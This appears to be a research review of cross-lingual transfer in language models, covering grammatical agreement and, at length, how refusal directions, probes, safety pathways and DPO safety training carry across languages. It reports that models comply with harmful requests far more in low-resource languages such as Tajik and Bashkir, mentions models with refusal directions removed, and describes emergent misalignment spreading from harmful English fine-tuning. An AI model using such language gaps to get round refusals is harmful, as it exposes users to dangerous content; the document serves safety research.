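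In "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", the verb agrees with *dogs*, although *donkey* is closer. A model trained only on sentences like "Dogs play" has no evidence for whether the verb should match the subject or the nearest noun. Yamaguchi and colleagues removed sentences like the cello example from the English training text. They first trained each model on another corpus in German, Russian, Japanese or English, either with or without such sentences, and measured whether including them there improved agreement in English.

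| First language | Gain with shared tokens | Gain with 1,000 shared tokens | Gain with no shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.5 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| German | 1.7 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Russian | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Japanese | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

The gains are in percentage points, on a test where guessing gives 50%. Typological distance appears to explain the first column but not the last, where English barely helped English even though the distance is zero. Identical grammar alone therefore did not make grammatical knowledge transfer, but a thousand shared tokens were enough to restore the transfer.

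With 1,000 tokens shared in every pair, German still helped more than Russian, and Russian more than Japanese. That is compatible with an effect of grammar, but four languages are too few to establish a trend. Japanese has very few informative sentences, so its smaller benefit may reflect less learning rather than worse transfer. On a second test, made from naturally occurring sentences, only English produced a reliable gain. Yamaguchi and colleagues also froze the model's layers before the second stage, which limited how well it could connect a new vocabulary to what it had learned.

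### 700 runs with artificial languages

Real languages never differ in only one respect, so Cosma (2026), in *An In-Vitro Study on Cross-Lingual Generalization in Language Models*, invented two languages, A and B, that differ only in their words. One stem, for example, becomes *nawcaqjna* in A and *agcaqujna* in B. The two languages have the same grammar, concepts and facts about which things have which properties.

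Over 700 training runs, Cosma independently varied how similar the words were, how much of the text was in B, how many tokens the vocabulary had, and whether the tokenizer's training text was balanced between the languages. A quarter of the property words in B never appeared in training, although their counterparts in A did. Cosma tested whether the model could produce a suitable withheld word in B. The test was lenient because each token of the word only had to be among the model's top 10% of choices.

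The share of text in language B and the size of the vocabulary mattered more than how similar the two languages' words were. Models with smaller vocabularies usually did better because the tokenizer cut words into pieces that both languages used, while a large vocabulary stored whole words that belonged to only one language. Balancing the tokenizer's training text often didn't help.

Cosma also calculated how many tokens each withheld word shared with words in the training text. This overlap correlated with success at 0.62. The paper's formula leaves out the word's own counterpart in A, so a high score may mean that the word's pieces were familiar in general, not that they linked it to its translation.

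The experiment shows that transfer can vary widely even when typological distance is zero. It can't show whether distance also matters, because the grammar never varied.

### Equal data, and a model trained mainly on Chinese

Issam and colleagues controlled the amount of data instead. They collected 64 million sentences in each of their 15 languages and removed sentences that mixed languages, including about 48 million in Indonesian. They trained small models on one language first and added English later. The first language's influence on the models' English grammar still followed its syntactic distance from English, and the relationship was stronger when the model had spent longer on the first language alone. A shortage of text can't explain this, so it is some of the better evidence for typology. Script remains a confound because it closely follows syntactic distance in this sample. The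 distances also include features imputed from related languages, so they partly measure ancestry.

Another way to separate data from distance is to change which language dominates the training data. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, compared LLaMA-2-7B, trained on about 90% English text, with Baichuan2-7B, which has the same architecture and size but was trained on about 55% Chinese text. They used brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, French or Chinese, and measured how well each model's activations predicted the listeners' brain activity. A score of 1 is the best that the noise in the scans allows.

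| Model | English | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B (mostly English) | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Baichuan2-7B (mostly Chinese) | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| BLOOM-7B (multilingual) | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The reversal shows that English has no special advantage, but it doesn't support the "not typology" in the title. The distance between English and Chinese is the same in both directions, so a theory based on distance from the model's main language predicts the same reversal. French could separate the two explanations, but the results are mixed. French is much closer to English than Chinese is, and LLaMA did better on French than on Chinese, as distance would predict. But French is also slightly closer to Chinese than English is, and Baichuan did worse on French than on English.

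In the paper's regressions, a language's share of the training text and its distance both contributed. Among the English-dominated models, the two had an absolute correlation of 0.89, so their effects are hard to separate. With three languages, the distance effect rests on about one degree of freedom. The data for each language also came from a different scanning site. The results for the multilingual models may be more useful, because neither distance nor training share predicted their scores. The study also measured how well models predict brain activity rather than transfer, so its design is more useful here than its numbers.

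### Typological features without the distance

The best case for typology as a predictor comes from Harmsen, Garst and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies*. They trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees, to predict the *ATLAS* transfer scores for 24 languages from 387 typological features. For a language left out of training, predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.71. A forest that used script, family, region and Wikipedia size instead reached 0.62, but the difference was too small to be reliable with 24 languages. Leaving out every language with a given script did not make the predictions worse, so the typological features are probably not a proxy for script.

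Yet overall typological similarity alone had a correlation of only 0.04 with the transfer scores, so the forest must have been using the features in some other way. A combination of features might identify a particular language, which would let the forest learn which languages are generally good sources or easy targets. Consistent with this explanation, the correlation fell to 0.41 when both languages in a pair were new to the forest. That is still a useful signal, but it is hard to interpret as evidence that similar grammars share mechanisms.

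### Is any of the difficulty intrinsic?

These experiments all concern pairs of languages. Shani and colleagues ask whether some languages are inherently harder for models, and conclude that this difficulty is rarely the main reason for poor performance. Their clearest example is morphology, or how languages build words. Early studies found that models were worse at predicting text in languages with many word forms. Later work found that much of the gap disappeared when tokenizers kept the meaningful parts of words intact, or when researchers adjusted the amount of text for differences in encoding. For instance, languages with many case endings looked harder with standard tokenizers than with ones that separated the endings consistently. Basic word order did not reliably predict how well a model learned a language.

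The review gives no overall estimate of how much of the gap comes from design. Many of its claims are that differences "shrink", usually without disappearing. It also finds less research on syntax than on morphology and tokenization, so its conclusion is weakest for syntax, where typology would matter most. The review leaves a role for typological distance in transfer between languages, because very different languages can interfere with one another when they compete for the same parameters. This interference also depends partly on design, since developers can give a model separate components for different languages.

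The answer matters more for fixing a failure than for predicting one. If standard tokenizers handle Turkish verbs badly, rich verb morphology will predict poor performance whether or not such verbs are hard to learn. But the fix would be a better tokenizer, and a developer who blamed the grammar might collect more Turkish text instead.

### Controls for a convincing study

Researchers need to choose the languages carefully first, because no later analysis can separate causes that always occur together in the sample. The sample needs languages that are distant from English but have plenty of text, such as Japanese and Korean, and languages that are close to English but have little text, such as Faroese. It also needs unrelated languages with similar grammar, and more than one language per script at each distance from English. Guo and colleagues estimate that it takes at least ten languages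 to detect an effect of the size they saw.

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The model saw less text | Equal training text, or matched models with different main languages |
| Shared script or tokens | Measure both for every pair, and test one language in two scripts |
| The probe or direction fails | Report how well it works in its own language, and check whether that varies with distance |
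| Any change to the activations has an effect | Directions from probes trained on shuffled labels |
| Pairs are not independent | Shuffle languages instead of pairs, and give each language its own baseline |
| Common ancestry | Add ancestry as a predictor, and use only recorded typological features |

Researchers should also state before the experiment which distance or feature they expect to matter. Otherwise they can try several and report the one that works.

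Even with these controls, a study of existing languages only observes differences in grammar. A stronger test would change the grammar and hold everything else fixed. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* varied structure this way, but separate models learned the languages. Cosma's artificial languages could extend the test to a single model. Both languages currently put the verb between the subject and the object, and Cosma notes that the framework allows other orders. Moving the verb to the end in one of them, while keeping the words, tokens and amount of text the same, would show how much the difference in word order reduces transfer.

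## Where refusal sits inside the model in different languages

Verb agreement differs between languages, so a model may handle it with different components in each. Refusal doesn't depend on grammar in that way, since a request for malware should get the same answer in Thai as in English. This suggests that a single refusal mechanism might serve all languages, with typology affecting only how well the model interprets the request. Researchers have looked for that mechanism much as they looked for number agreement, by searching for a direction in the activations.

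### How researchers find a refusal direction

They run a model on many harmful and harmless requests, save the activations at one layer and one token position, and subtract one average from the other:

refusal direction = average activation for harmful requests − average activation for harmless requests

If the English averages are (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, −1) for harmless ones, the direction is their difference, (4, 3). If the German averages are (7, 9) and (3, 6), the direction is also (4, 3), even though the German activations lie elsewhere. The two directions are parallel, so their cosine similarity is 1.

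In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that refusal directions are nearly parallel across "safety-aligned" languages, meaning those in which models reliably refuse harmful requests.

A difference of averages captures everything that differs on average between the two sets of requests. A well-trained model usually refuses the harmful requests and answers the others, so the direction mixes information about harm with signs that the model is about to refuse. Wang and colleagues call it a refusal direction, while Aziz and colleagues use essentially the same formula and call the result a harmfulness direction. In a language where the model rarely refuses, the formula may capture only the information about harm.

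Researchers can strengthen refusal by steering the model with this direction. When Wang and colleagues added the English direction in Gemma-2-9B, the compliance rate fell to zero in most of their 14 languages. In Yoruba, it fell only from about 58% to 28%. Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in their set, so they couldn't tell whether the weaker effect was specific to Yoruba.

### Five languages in one model

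*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) to the same dataset. The experiments used one model, Qwen2.5-14B. The resource class in the table is a common rating from 0 to 5.

| Language | Resource class | Compliance rate | Separation of harmful and harmless requests | Compliance after adding the English direction |
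|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9% | 0.356 | – |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7% | 0.169 | 1% |
| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5% | 0.085 | – |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9% | 0.046 | 41% |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0% | 0.065 | 43% |

Compliance rises steadily as the resource class falls. It doesn't follow the number of speakers, since Yoruba has about 47 million native speakers and Belarusian about 5 million. An automatic classifier judged which answers were refusals.

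The separation column is a silhouette score. For each request, it compares the average distance a to requests in the same group with the average distance b to requests in the other group:

silhouette score = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

If a harmful request is on average 8 units from other harmful requests and 10 from harmless ones, its score is (10 − 8)/10 = 0.2. A score near 0 means the groups overlap. By this measure, the model separates harmful from harmless requests much less clearly in Tajik and Bashkir than in English.

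However, the score predicts refusal poorly. In Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues found better separation in Yoruba (0.317) than in German (0.218), although the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. This may be partly because the score uses distances across all the activations. Two groups can differ cleanly along one direction and still get a low score because the requests vary in many other ways, such as topic and length.

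Ivanova also measured separation only at layer 30, which gave the best direction for English. At that layer, the Bashkir direction was nearly orthogonal to the English one (cosine similarity −0.01). But Bashkir was most similar to English around layers 35 to 40, and Tajik around layers 20 to 25. The model may represent harm in these languages at a different depth than in English, in which case the scores in the table understate the separation.

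Adding the English direction removed nearly all compliance in Belarusian but only about half in Bashkir and Tajik. Ivanova attributes the smaller effect to a weak match between the model's representations of those two languages and its representations of English. The amount added could also matter. Aziz and colleagues added a similar direction in varying amounts and found that low-resource languages needed more of it than high-resource ones, so an amount that works for English may be too small for Tajik.

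The translations are another possible cause, because the model is less likely to refuse a harmful request if the translation obscures what makes it harmful. Ivanova machine-translated the requests, checked the results using a knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, and is least confident about the Bashkir translations.

### Tajik, Thai and Persian

Common ancestry with English is not enough to make refusal transfer. Tajik is an Indo-European language, like English, yet Qwen2.5-14B complied with 92% of harmful requests in Tajik. Thai is unrelated to both, but Wang and colleagues classed it as safety-aligned. The compliance rates in Thai were 4.5% for Gemma-2-9B, 10.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and 21.0% for Qwen2.5-7B.

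This is weak evidence about typology, because related languages can differ widely in grammar. Neither study calculated how far Tajik or Thai is from English, and which one is closer depends on the feature. Dryer's *Datapoint Tajik / Order of Subject, Object and Verb* lists Tajik as verb-final, whereas Thai puts the verb between the subject and the object, as English does. But Tajik verbs, unlike Thai verbs, agree with their subjects. Tajik also resembles English in having prepositions (Dryer, *Datapoint Tajik / Order of Adposition and Noun Phrase*) and in putting words like "because" at the start of their clause (Dryer, *Datapoint Tajik / Order of Adverbial Subordinator and Clause*). If verb position is what matters, typology would even predict the results for Tajik and Thai.

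Persian is a more useful comparison because it is so similar to Tajik that speakers of the two can largely understand each other, but Persian uses the Arabic script and Tajik uses Cyrillic. In the tests by Aziz and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B refused 67% of harmful requests in Persian, Llama-3.1-8B 68% and Gemma-2-9B 92%. Qwen2.5-14B refused only 8% in Tajik. A small difference in grammar can't plausibly explain such a large gap. The amount of training text and the script are more likely causes, although the models, translations and judges also differed.

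Refusal carries over to Belarusian but not to Tajik, even though both use Cyrillic, so the script alone doesn't explain the difference. This may be because Belarusian shares its script and much of its vocabulary with Russian, which has a great deal of text, whereas Persian, Tajik's best-documented relative, is written in another script. Testing Persian and Russian in Qwen2.5-14B with the same requests would be a simple way to check.

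### Does the model miss the harm or fail to refuse?

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may not have represented the request as harmful, or it may have represented it as harmful and still not refused. Aziz and colleagues argue that the second is more common, because their direction still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones in languages where the models seldom refused. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower along that direction.

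A model can usually score harmful requests above harmless ones and still fail to refuse most of them, as an invented example shows. Suppose harmless requests score 0 on average in every language and harmful English requests average 4. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the model refuses anything above 2. It refuses about 98% of harmful English requests. If harmful Swahili requests average only 1.6, the model refuses about 34% of them, even though a random harmful Swahili request scores higher than a random harmless one 87% of the time.

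Raising the scores by adding the direction recovered much of the refusal in low-resource languages, which is stronger evidence than the ranking alone that low scores are the problem. But adding the direction for every request could make a model refuse harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier on the activations and added the direction only for requests it labeled harmful. They adjusted the classifier for each language with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples.

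Across three models and six low-resource languages, the method raised refusal of harmful requests from 44% to 67% and refusal of harmless ones from about 10% to 13%. Without any examples in the target language, it still helped Qwen and Gemma but made Llama worse. So the information carries over from other languages, but the right cutoff sometimes doesn't.

In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures were harmful requests that the classifier had missed. In Qwen, 68% were requests that the classifier had caught but the model still answered after the researchers added the direction. The most striking case was Amharic, where the classifier flagged 84% of harmful requests, yet Qwen answered 52% of all harmful requests in the language. Something besides low scores along this direction evidently also stops Qwen from refusing.

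Two other papers support the view that information about harm is usually present. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) found that the English and Indian-language harm directions in Sarvam-30B, a model built for Indian languages, had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 in the middle of the network. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* reports that the refusal mechanism exists but does not activate for requests in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa. The paper proposes applying the English direction as the model runs, without retraining.

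### How much of the English signal is left?

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They calculated a harmful-minus-harmless difference for English and for each of four African languages, then measured how much of the English difference the other language retained:

retained share = (English difference · target difference) / (English difference · English difference) × 100%

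If the English difference is (10, 0) and the Twi difference is (2, 6), the retained share is 20/100 = 20%. The Twi requests still differ clearly, but mostly along another direction. A low share can therefore mean that the difference is small or that it points in a different direction. The table gives the retained share at layer 16 for direct translations that native speakers corrected.

| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
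|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Llama | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

Eleven of the 12 values are below 10%, and half are negative. The exception is Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. Swahili has a negative value in the other two models, and distance from English can't explain that difference. Rewriting the requests to fit the local culture barely changed the results.

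Part of the conflict with Aziz and colleagues comes from differences in what was measured. In the invented example above, Swahili retained only 40% of the English gap, but the ranking was still right 87% of the time. At 10%, it would be right only about 61% of the time. A negative share means harmful requests score lower on average than harmless ones, so the ranking would normally be worse than chance. Yet the rankings by Aziz and colleagues were far better than chance even in Amharic and Swahili.

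The studies must therefore differ in more than their formulas. Oppong and colleagues used a direction from English alone and reported one layer for every model. Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages and chose the layer where the direction had the greatest effect, which was the 10th in Llama and the 15th in Qwen. The two studies also used different requests. Calculating both measures on the same activations would show which of these differences matters.

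Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational because they did not change any activations. They also warn that tokenizers split Amharic into such small pieces that the splitting may distort the geometry before refusal plays any role. Their interpretation is closer to the opposing view than one would expect from their numbers. In one example, Mistral gave a coherent Swahili answer to a harmful request, and they took this as a sign that it understood the request and still did not refuse.

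### When the information about harm is weak too

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) found evidence for both kinds of failure. They tested 18 languages in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. For each of 385 harmful requests, they wrote a harmless one with the same structure and a similar length. This improves on the work of Aziz and colleagues, who took their harmless requests from a separate collection of everyday instructions, so their direction could partly reflect differences in wording or topic.

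With ordinary translations, probes trained separately in each high- and middle-resource language ranked a harmful request above a harmless one at least 85% of the time, including in languages where the models often complied with harmful requests. The probes did worse in the lowest-resource languages, and those for Yoruba and Zulu approached chance in the later layers. For these languages, adding a refusal direction may not be enough, because the model has less information about which requests to refuse.

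Swahili did much worse than Turkish, Indonesian and Hindi, the other languages in its group. Ifebi and colleagues take this as a sign that resource level is an imperfect guide to risk. But they placed Swahili one group above the bottom, whereas Aziz and colleagues put it in their lowest group because of its small share of web text. Swahili may look unusual because of how it was classified.

Ifebi and colleagues also measured the angle between the directions the probes used in English and in other languages. An angle of 0° means the directions match, and 90° means they are unrelated. The angles were 40° to 65° for high-resource languages and 85° to 90° for the lowest-resource ones.

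Even the smaller angles are surprising, because Wang and colleagues found nearly parallel directions for German and Chinese in two of the same models. The probes may be responsible, since each has thousands of weights to learn from 770 requests. Many different directions could fit that data about equally well, whereas a difference of averages is more stable. Two probes trained on different English requests might also end up far apart, and the angle between them would be a baseline for the angles between languages.

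| Study | Measure | Result in low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues | How often a direction from ten other languages ranks harmful requests higher | Far above chance in every language |
| Oppong and colleagues | Share of the English difference that remains | Under 10% in 11 of 12 pairings |
| Ifebi and colleagues | How often a probe trained in the same language ranks harmful requests higher | High in the middle groups, near chance for Yoruba and Zulu in late layers |

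The evidence suggests that in languages a model knows moderately well, it represents harm but fails to refuse, because information about harm is easy to read from its activations and adding the refusal direction increases refusal. It is unclear whether this also holds for the languages with the least text. The results for Yoruba conflict, perhaps because Aziz and colleagues looked at middle layers, while the probes failed mainly in later ones.

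### Pathways that other languages share with English

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied refusals in English and nine other languages. For each language, they found neurons that contributed strongly to refusals but not to ordinary answers. They then linked neurons in neighboring layers if they tended to be active together on harmful requests, or if changing one had a large effect on the other. They call the linked neurons a safety pathway.

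Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B gave fewer unsafe answers in languages whose pathways overlapped more with the English ones. This fits the idea that the models reuse the English mechanism for other languages. But the safer languages also had more pathways in total, and a larger set will usually overlap more with any other set. The share of each language's pathways that overlap with the English ones would be more informative.

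Miao and colleagues then trained only the parameters in the English pathways, between 0.46% and 0.71% of each model, on refusals in English and other languages. As a control, they trained the same number of randomly chosen pathways. The table gives the average percentage of unsafe answers on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in many languages.

| Model | Before training | Random pathways | Safety pathways |
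|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.9 | 9.6 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1 | 26.9 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9 | 9.0 | 5.0 |

In Gemma and Qwen, most of the improvement depended on which parameters were chosen. In Llama, random pathways achieved about 85% of the improvement, so the Llama result is much weaker evidence of where refusal sits.

Safety also improved in languages left out of the training data. When Miao and colleagues trained Gemma with five languages left out one at a time, unsafe answers in the omitted language fell from 10.1% to 3.9% on average. Korean improved from 10.2% to 1.9%, while Afrikaans, a close relative of English, improved only from 4.4% to 2.9%. Afrikaans had less room to improve, but the gains show no obvious advantage for languages close to English. Training on English data alone worked less well than training on several languages. In Qwen, 23% of answers on MultiJail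 were still unsafe after English-only training, compared with 8% after the full method.

### None of these studies tested typology

Wang and colleagues state that the effect of refusal directions appears independent of typology, script and resource level. They chose varied languages but did not measure typological distance or compare it with the similarity of the directions. Ivanova and Ifebi and colleagues organize their results by safety and resource level, and Miao and colleagues report that languages with more pretraining text generally had safety signals more like those in English. Aziz and colleagues come closest to testing the role of typology. When they adjusted their classifier with examples from one low-resource language and applied it to another, they saw no stable pattern by family or script, but they say six languages are too few for a conclusion about typology.

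Their refusal rates show a possible effect of verb position. Of the seven languages they group as medium-resource, Korean, Hindi and Persian put the verb last, while Arabic, Thai, Greek and Hebrew do not. The table gives each set's average refusal rate for harmful requests.

| Model | Korean, Hindi, Persian | Arabic, Thai, Greek, Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.2% | 77.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91.1% | 93.6% |
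| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.8% | 75.7% |

In Gemma and Llama, each of the three verb-final languages had a lower refusal rate than any of the other four. Japanese, the only verb-final language in the high-resource group, had the lowest rate in that group in every model. Among the six low-resource languages, however, the refusal rates of the verb-final languages overlapped with those of the others.

This could easily be a coincidence, because the pattern appears only when the results are sorted afterward and involves few languages. Verb position could also stand in for another difference, such as the amount of web text, which can vary up to tenfold between languages even within the medium-resource group. A proper test would use more languages and compare refusal with both syntactic distance and each language's exact share of the text.

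## How far safety training in one language reaches others

The studies of refusal directions mostly examined models after developers had finished training them. To find out how far safety training itself reaches, researchers train a model in one language and test it in others. Most of them use direct preference optimization (DPO), which has three steps:

1. Researchers collect prompts and pair each one with two responses. For a harmful request, the preferred response is a refusal and the other is a harmful answer.
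2. They calculate how probable the model finds each response.
3. They adjust the model's weights to make the preferred response more probable relative to the other, and repeat this over thousands of pairs.

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, give a simplified formula for the quantity that training reduces. It is equivalent to:

loss = −log [ p(refusal) / (p(refusal) + p(harmful answer)) ]

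The loss is 0.69 if the two responses are equally probable and 0.11 if the refusal is nine times as probable. The full version of DPO measures both probabilities relative to the model before training, which discourages large changes. If every pair is in English, the loss includes no Swahili text, so the model's Swahili answers can change only through weights that affect both languages.

### Less toxic text in 17 languages

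*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) provided early evidence that English preference training can carry over to other languages. Li and colleagues used DPO to train six models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They then gave the models prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, in 17 languages, and sampled 25 continuations of each prompt.

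The share of prompts for which mGPT produced at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% before training to 3.9% after. In the four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it fell from 49–64% to 15–23%. Li and colleagues think the effect was smaller there because they trained less than 2% of those models' parameters.

Using English text, they also identified 36 neurons in mGPT that make toxic words more likely, some of them in several languages. Lowering the activity of these neurons reduced the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO training also made these neurons less active in every language, which is probably why its effect transferred between languages.

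Toxicity fell more in some languages than in others. For each language, Li and colleagues measured how often they could use mGPT's activations to match a prompt with its English translation. This accuracy correlated with the reduction in toxicity at 0.73. Romance and Germanic languages had the highest accuracy and improved most, while Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least. Those four differ more from English, but they also had the least text in mGPT's training data. The Czech result suggests that the amount of text matters, because Czech improved little even though it uses the Latin alphabet and has the same basic word order as English.

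Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests may be harder than making it less toxic, because the model has to recognize that a request is harmful rather than only avoid certain words. Earlier studies that Li and colleagues cite found that refusal training transferred poorly, even to Chinese.

### Refusals in 12 European languages

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested refusal training with RefusEU, a dataset of harmful requests in 12 European languages. They started with two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. They retrained each model with DPO on four sets of languages, then tested it on 1,400 new requests per language.

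The table gives the percentage of requests that received a harmful answer. The higher-resource languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The lower-resource ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training data | Pairs | 8B, higher-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, higher-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
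| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six higher-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

English training alone removed most harmful answers in every language. The test was favorable because the training and test requests came from the same generator. The original Llama models had also learned to refuse to some extent in these languages, so English training may have restored an existing mechanism rather than built a new one.

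Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that safety training in English alone is not enough, but only their results for the larger model clearly support this. In the paper's figures, training on all 12 languages gave the lowest average for the 70B model, but the 8B model did worse with all 12 languages (3.5% on average) than with English alone (2.5%). NASK, the Polish institute where two of the researchers work, states that training on all 12 languages gave the lowest average for both models, which contradicts these figures.

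The 8B model's apparent safety after English training may partly reflect a general loss of ability in the lower-resource languages. It replied in the user's language to only 47% of requests in these languages, and to 23% in Slovak, probably because it switched to English. On everyday tasks such as rephrasing a sentence, its correctness score in these languages fell from 2.05 to 1.14 on a scale from 1 to 5. The paper's tables for fluency and correctness repeat some columns exactly, so the scores may contain errors. The 70B model almost always replied in the user's language.

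For the 70B model, adding languages also meant adding data, so the table doesn't show which of the two helped. Small differences may also be due to chance. Both of the largest training sets included the same number of Polish examples, yet the 70B model gave harmful answers to 8.3% of Polish requests after training on one and 0.6% after training on the other.

### Do related languages help each other?

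Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on one language at a time. They report that safety transfers better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers in each of these four languages after training on the related language and on three other languages.

| Test language | Trained in its relative | Trained in English | Trained in French | Trained in German |
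|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 3.9 (Czech) | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Czech | 5.6 (Polish) | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Portuguese | 1.9 (Spanish) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Spanish | 2.1 (Portuguese) | 0.4 | 1.1 | 3.4 |

English and French were better training languages than the relative in all four cases. For Polish and Czech, German was too.

The claim about related languages rests instead on their results rising and falling together as the training language changes. In the published figures, the results for Polish and Czech have a correlation of 0.94, but those for Polish and Spanish have a correlation of 0.95. Some training languages, such as English, work well for nearly every test language, and others, such as Latvian, work badly for nearly all of them. This is enough to make the results for any two test languages look similar.

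A fairer test allows for how well each training language works in general and how hard each test language is:

expected result = average for training language + average for test language − overall average

For training in Portuguese and testing in Spanish, this gives 11.5 + 7.8 − 9.7 = 9.6%. The actual result was 2.1%, which is 7.5 points better than expected. Czech training was 4.1 points better than expected for Polish, and Spanish training was 3.4 points better for Portuguese. But Polish training was only 0.1 points better for Czech, while Portuguese training was 4.8 points better for Polish, a much more distant language. Close relatives may have some advantage, but with one training run per language, it is hard to distinguish from noise.

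Even if the advantage is real, both pairs are close in ancestry, vocabulary and grammar, so they can't show which of the three matters. All 12 languages are also Indo-European and written in the Latin alphabet. It would be useful to add Romanian and Bulgarian, which share some grammar but belong to different branches and use different scripts.

Czech and Slovak provide some evidence against grammar as the main factor. The two languages are so similar that they must be almost equally distant from English. Yet after English-only training, the 70B model gave harmful answers to 3.2% of requests in Czech and 13.5% in Slovak.

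Closeness also did not guarantee transfer to Italian. French was the second-best training language overall, but its worst result was in Italian, where 13.4% of requests still received harmful answers. In *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, Wu and Brandao (2026) studied transfer from English to Italian in small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good responses without showing it bad ones. English training sometimes failed to make the models safer in Italian, and it made some models worse.

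Training on both English and Italian also did worse than other methods, such as adding safety instructions to the prompt. If Italian examples don't reliably help in Italian, the problem probably lies more in the training method than in transfer across the distance from English to Italian. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2025) found inconsistent safety across English, French, German, Italian and Spanish in ten models, so large amounts of text and similar grammar don't ensure equal safety.

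### Harmful training spreads too

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tests whether this spreads between languages. The researchers fine-tuned Tiny Aya models on harmful English text and tested them in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba.

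The misalignment spread to all seven other languages, but unevenly. The model appears to have a direction for misalignment that is shared across languages, and the effect was stronger in languages whose representations overlapped more with that direction. Likewise, English training reduced toxicity most in languages that mGPT represented similarly to English.

If safety training and harmful training both spread through shared representations, a language that benefits little from English safety training may also be less affected by harmful English training, so distance from English could limit both. Neither result shows that this distance is grammatical. Hindi and Urdu, which differ mainly in script, would make a good comparison in this experiment.

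Fine-tuning on harmless data can affect a model's safety in other languages. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the effect depends on the languages used for training and testing, and that compliance with harmful requests rose fourfold in some cases. Fine-tuning in languages other than English often changed the model's internal representations less than fine-tuning in English, but it could still push the model toward answering or refusing too often. A developer who fine-tunes a model on ordinary Hindi text and checks its safety only in English could miss a serious problem.

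### Does distance cause the gap?

Some researchers state more directly that safety declines with distance from English. In *Lost in Translation?*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 280 harmful prompts in English and five Indian languages. The models refused between 21% and 44% of the harmful requests in the Indian languages. The paper compares this with results for French, Spanish and German, where models refused 81% to 86%.

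The European figures come from another study with different models and prompts. In Shukla and colleagues' experiment, the models refused only 39.3% of requests in English, a lower rate than in Hindi (43.8%) or Marathi (40.7%). The gap between 80% and 40% is therefore mostly due to the different setups, not the languages.

Harmful answers did become more common within their own experiment, but not in a way that clearly follows language family.

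| Language | Family | Script | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Indo-European | Latin | 4.7 |
| Hindi | Indo-European | Devanagari | 6.1 |
| Assamese | Indo-European | Bengali–Assamese | 10.2 |
| Marathi | Indo-European | Devanagari | 10.4 |
| Kannada | Dravidian | Kannada | 21.1 |
| Gujarati | Indo-European | Gujarati | 22.0 |

Gujarati is related to Hindi and Marathi, but its result is almost the same as that of Kannada, which is unrelated to them. Script fits the figures better than ancestry does. Marathi shares its script with Hindi, and Assamese shares most of its script with Bengali, while Gujarati and Kannada each have their own. With so few languages, this could easily be a coincidence.

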